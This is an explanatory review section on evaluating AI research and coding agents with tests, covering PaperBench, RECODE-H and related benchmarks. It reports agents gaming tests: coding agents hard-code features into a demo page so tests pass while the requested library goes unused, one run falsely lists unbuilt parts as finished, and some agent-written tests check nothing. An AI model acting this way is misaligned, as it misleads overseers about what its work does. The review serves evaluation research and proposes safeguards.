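Narrow tests make faults easier to locate, and they are also cheap and easy to repeat. A test of a deterministic function takes seconds and gives the same result every time. By contrast, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) estimate in *PaperBench* that one 12-hour attempt to replicate a paper with OpenAI's o1 costs $400 in model fees, plus $66 for a model judge to grade it. Results can also vary a lot between attempts. On one paper, GPT-4o scored 0%, 19% and 12% in three runs.

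A narrow test can catch mistakes that a whole experiment misses. Suppose a new loss function raises a model's accuracy from 78% to 80%. Under AutoExperiment's 5% rule, any result from 76% to 84% passes, so an agent that left out the new loss function would still pass. An equivalence test of the loss function would catch the omission.

Testing a whole experiment also requires a reference experiment that works. Wang and colleagues checked 1,463 results from 36 machine-learning papers published in 2026, and the official code gave compatible numbers for only 70.3% of the results. For the rest, the numbers disagreed, the code failed or the experiment needed too many resources. A builder could still test individual functions from many of those projects.

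### What narrow tests leave out

The main objection to narrow tests is that experiments often go wrong in the code and decisions around the new method. *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that papers specify the core algorithm but leave much of the experimental framework implicit. An agent building the project from scratch has to work out those details itself, but a masked-segment test usually supplies them.

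Dividing the work into parts is also a skill. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) observes that SciCode does not test whether a model can do this, because experts do it for the model. The paper also describes results from ScienceAgentBench, which asks for complete data-analysis programs. An agent using Claude wrote programs that ran in 92.2% of the tasks, but it completed only 32.4% of the tasks correctly, even with the best of three attempts.

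Agents do much better when authors supply more of the project. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning papers, the best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% of those without trained models, and 12% of those without code. The three groups contain different papers, so the missing material may not explain the whole drop. But an agent's score on a benchmark that supplies nearly all of the code is probably a poor guide to how it would do with none.

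A builder could use both kinds of test, first running the whole experiment to find out whether something is wrong, then using equivalence tests to locate the fault. This works only where the agent's functions correspond to the authors'.

### Grading a whole replication

PaperBench uses 20 papers from a 2024 conference, and agents may not look at the authors' code. One author of each paper helped write its rubric. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total, covering whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran and whether the results matched the paper's. In the main 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 21.0%. It scored 35.4% for writing code, 1.8% for running it and 0.7% for matching results.

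The highest recent scores are for PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the code and never runs it. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7%, just above the 73.5% of DeepCode, an earlier system. On three of the papers, human experts scored 72.4% for writing code but only 8.9% for matching results. Li and colleagues give the 72.4% as the experts' replication score when they describe DeepCode as surpassing them. For o1, Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between Code-Dev scores and full PaperBench scores, so a Code-Dev score of 73.7% is weak evidence of how often these systems reproduce a paper's findings.

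Newer models still have trouble finishing replications in other sciences. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested ten agents, including one that used GPT-6 Astra, on 93 tasks in fields such as chemistry and photonics. Their average rubric scores ranged from 27.5% to 59.1%. The best agent scored above 90% on only 13 tasks, and no agent scored that high on 71 of the 93. The agents often made good progress building the model and running the simulation, but then failed to produce valid evidence for the original paper's claim.

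## What changes when the agent can run or write the tests?

The meaning of a passing test depends on whether the agent could run the test while working and whether it wrote the test itself. A benchmark may run its tests only once, on a finished answer. When most people use a coding agent, it usually runs tests as it works, fixes what fails and stops when everything passes, and it has often written those tests itself.

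| Setting | What the agent learns from the tests | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests, run once | Nothing | The agent's only submission matches the reference on the inputs tested |
| Feedback after each attempt | That the code failed, and perhaps why | The agent reached a matching version with that much help |
| Tests the agent can run freely | Which tests fail, as often as it likes | The final version does what these tests check |
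| Tests the agent writes itself | Whether its code meets its own expectations | The code and the tests agree with each other |

AutoExperiment falls between the first two settings, because its agents could run the experiments but had no correct results to compare with their own.

### Feedback after each attempt

*RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has 102 tasks built from research papers published since 2023 and their official repositories. A task can require several functions or a whole class. The equivalence tests for each task use a fixed random seed and must run at least 80% of the reference code. The agent submits a version, gets feedback and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

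The feedback comes in five levels, each adding to the one before:

- **Level 0:** the agent learns that its code failed and can read the log.
- **Level 1:** it also gets a short description of the error.
- **Level 2:** it gets an explanation of the cause.
- **Level 3:** it gets instructions in words for fixing the error.
- **Level 4:** it gets the correct code from the reference.

OpenAI's o4-mini plays the researcher who gives feedback. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved within ten rounds. All models in the table are from 2025.

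| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.4% | 45.1% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 38.2% | 47.1% | 52.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.9% | 10.8% | 16.7% | 19.6% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7% | 24.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.8% | 26.5% | 43.1% | 49.0% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8% | 27.5% | 34.3% | 47.1% | 58.8% |
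| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 16.7% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 58.8% |

Even the 29.4% at level 0 depends almost entirely on retries. Miao and colleagues also report the average of 1/k, where k is the round in which a task first passed. For GPT-5 at level 0 this average is 6.0%, so if unsolved tasks count as zero, the 30 solved tasks add up to about 6.1. Each adds at least 0.1, which means that no more than three can have passed in the first round. With a single submission, GPT-5 would have scored about 3% at most. (That first submission was a hurried one, because the agent could take only three actions, such as reading or writing a file, before each submission.)

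For four of the seven models, the largest gain came at level 4, where the feedback contains the answer, although Miao and colleagues emphasise the gain from level 0 to level 1. A pass at level 4 mostly shows that the agent can fit the right code into a project. GPT-5 still failed 29 tasks at that level.

Feedback can also prevent false failures. If a candidate adds the losses in a batch and the reference averages them, the simulated researcher, o4-mini, can point this out because it sees the reference and notes on where the reference differs from the paper. This kind of help probably mattered a lot, since about half of GPT-5's errors fell into a category that covers missing background knowledge and unstated assumptions. However, a pass after such feedback doesn't show that the model could get the method from the paper, and a researcher trying out someone else's method wouldn't have a reference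 to consult.

Retries also give wrong code more chances to pass. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's tasks, and gets those right on 50% of its attempts. It can't solve the other half, but each wrong answer there has a 5% chance of passing the tests. With one attempt per task, about 9% of the solutions that pass are wrong. If the model gets up to ten independent attempts per task and stops at the first pass, about 29% are wrong, because it soon solves nearly everything it can and keeps trying on the rest.

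### Tests the agent can run freely

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied what happens when an agent can run the tests whenever it likes. They asked GitHub's Copilot command-line agent to rebuild an interactive data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, as a reusable library for the web framework Angular. The original is written for React, another web framework, and the agent had its code and could run it. They scored the new table by how many of 222 differential tests it passed.

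The agent did nine runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. It had no access to the tests in six of the 18 runs. In the other 12 it could run them, but saw only their names and whether they passed.

Without access to the tests, scores ranged from 148 to 189. With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The twelfth, a GPT-5.5 run, never ran the tests and scored 161. Agents with access also tended to work for much longer. Claude's runs took 65 to 221 minutes with access and 17 to 27 without it.

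Yet in 7 of the 12 runs with test access, part of the requested library was missing or unused. The tests can observe a table only when an application displays it, so they ran on a demo page that the agent had also built. In those seven runs, the agent had written some of the table's features directly into the demo. The tests passed, but for those features the library contained either code that the tests had never run or no code at all.

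Ma and colleagues found this by auditing four features: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. For each feature, a script located the library code, checked whether it implemented the feature's logic, such as tracking which rows are selected, and looked for places where the demo called it. Across the 12 runs, this gave 48 cases. The demo used the library's version in 28 of them, the library had a version that the demo didn't use in 12, and the library had no version in 8. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although its final message listed the library's parts as finished.

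They confirmed the audit by *ablation*, disabling a part to see what changes. They replaced the library code for each of the 12 unused features with code that does nothing, then reran that feature's tests. None of the results changed. When they did the same to three features the audit had classed as used, some tests failed each time. For column resizing in one Claude run, the number of passing tests fell from 29 to 17.

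Instructions helped Claude more than GPT-5.5. In half of the runs with access, the agent was told to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal. All three Claude runs with this instruction used the library throughout, but two of the three GPT-5.5 runs did not.

The comparison with the six no-access runs is imperfect. Those agents built no demo, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each library and connected it themselves, which meant that no library could go unused. One of the six libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation, although the published results count that feature as in use. The demos also affected the scores; correcting one lowered a score from 170 to 148.

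This was interface code, written by two models in one product for one task, so 7 out of 12 doesn't show how often the same thing happens in research code. A masked-segment test largely avoids the problem, because it calls the function in the place where the agent had to write it. But tests that check only an experiment's final number can miss it. Suppose a researcher asks for a new loss function in its own file. The agent writes it there, but also puts a second version in the training script, which the experiment uses instead. The final number is right, but a colleague who imports the function from its file gets code that the experiment never ran.

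Access to the tests doesn't guarantee a high score either. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents build whole projects from a written description. Showing them every grading test raised scores substantially, but the overall score stayed below 60%.

Visible tests can also give agents details that a fair task should have stated. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents handled a series of requests on the same project. Leaving the tests for earlier requests in the project raised two models' scores by 4 to 5 percentage points. Those tests helped agents avoid breaking existing features, but they also revealed names and conventions that later tests assumed.

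### Tests the agent writes itself

An agent that misunderstands a method can put the same mistake into its code and its tests. If it thinks the Huber loss is e²/2 for every error, its tests for large errors will expect the same wrong values that its code returns.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined agent-written programs for finite element analysis, which simulates a physical object by dividing it into small pieces. In 71 cases (28.5%), an agent's code and the calculations it used to check that code shared an unverified assumption or error. In other cases, the tests were too narrow. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested one solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver passed all of those tests but failed the benchmark's test on a distorted mesh.

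TensorBench grades agents partly with tests they write themselves. Yan and Kjolstad gave agents 199 tasks, nearly all of which required a new feature and tests for it. A run passes if all the project's old tests and all the agent's new ones succeed. Pass rates ranged from 22.1% for Qwen3-Coder-480B to 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Some of the new tests checked nothing. For example, a test might call the new function but never check what it returns. Two model judges read the code and tests from every run, and for most agents a verdict counted only if both judges agreed. They found at least one test that checked nothing in 25.5% of the judged Qwen3 runs (36 of 141) and 17.9% of the judged Gemini 3.1 Pro runs (20 of 112). They found none in the judged runs of the three agents using OpenAI's models.

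These percentages include failed runs, so they are not shares of passes. A run with one empty test may also have many good ones. The percentages leave out 58 other Qwen3 runs and 87 other Gemini runs on which the judges disagreed. Yan and Kjolstad don't report how many of Qwen3's 44 passes or Gemini's 63 depended on empty tests, and they treat both pass rates as upper bounds.

The same rule can penalise an agent for testing carefully. One task was to add dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 53 tests, and 52 passed. The other test caught a real bug that converted 64-bit numbers to 32-bit ones, so the run failed. If the agent had left that test out, the same code would have passed.

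Newer models still write much better code than tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs, asked for a full set of tests for each, and ran the tests on versions of the programs with planted faults. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults, and GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%. When the same two models wrote the programs instead, their code passed 91.8% and 92.7% of the reference tests.

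When Egashira and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program as a reference while it wrote tests, the share of faults it caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The program can supply the right output for any input, but the agent still has to choose inputs that expose a fault. Many of the agent's tests covered a feature's basic use and left out unusual combinations.

Agents can also write tests that are too strict. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), agents wrote checks for whether code meets a specification. None of the four agents produced checks that were both accurate and thorough on more than 63% of the tasks, mainly because the checks copied details of the reference implementation the agents had seen and enforced requirements that weren't in the specification. A research agent that writes tests from a reference implementation could easily make the same mistake and reject valid alternatives.

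### Held-out tests, inspection and ablation

The most direct remedy is to keep some tests away from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The agent could run tests of each separate feature, while the held-out tests used several features together. Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 points lower. The gaps tended to be largest on the biggest programs, so a single masked function would probably show a smaller gap. The gap includes both deliberate gaming of the tests and unintentional failures to make the features work together, although Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking.

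Held-out tests are useful only if they differ meaningfully from the visible ones. If the visible tests of a loss function use batches of one, the held-out tests should include larger batches. Held-out tests also stop being held out once somebody sends their failures to the agent as feedback.

A second agent can write the held-out tests, as long as it starts from the specification and doesn't see the first agent's reasoning. Sion and April (2026) tried this in *Who Verifies the Builder?* on three small services, such as a room-booking system, with 46 planted faults. The tests that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote while building the programs caught 85.1% of the faults. A fresh copy of the same model, which wrote tests from the specification and then added more after reading the code, caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5 in that second role caught 85.1%, so switching to a different company's model didn't help here.

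The original programs were correct in all 15 trials, so the study didn't test whether a fresh reader would catch a real misreading of the specification. A research paper is usually much less precise than these specifications, which makes misreadings more likely. The extra tests also produced false failures. Even after Sion and April corrected a fault in their own test runner, the fresh copy's tests rejected a correct program in 8 of the 15 trials. But the fresh copy often pointed out questions that the specification left open, which the first agent never did in its tests. A similar list of questions about a paper would show where false failures are likely.

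Inspecting the delivered code can reveal problems that don't show up in its output. The reviewer can start with the script that produces the main result and trace which functions it calls. This should reveal any second copy of the loss function, and perhaps any test examples in the training set. The reviewer should also read the agent's tests, though they can be hard to judge. TensorBench's two judges often disagreed about whether a run showed signs of gaming the tests, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37.

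Ablation lets a researcher check whether an experiment uses the new loss function without reading as much code. The researcher makes the function raise an error and runs the experiment again. If the experiment still finishes normally, it probably never called the function. Replacing the function with the standard loss instead tests whether the new one affects the result. If the accuracy barely changes, the function may be unused or may have little effect.

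Mutation testing applies the same idea to the agent's tests, and can pick out the ones that check nothing.
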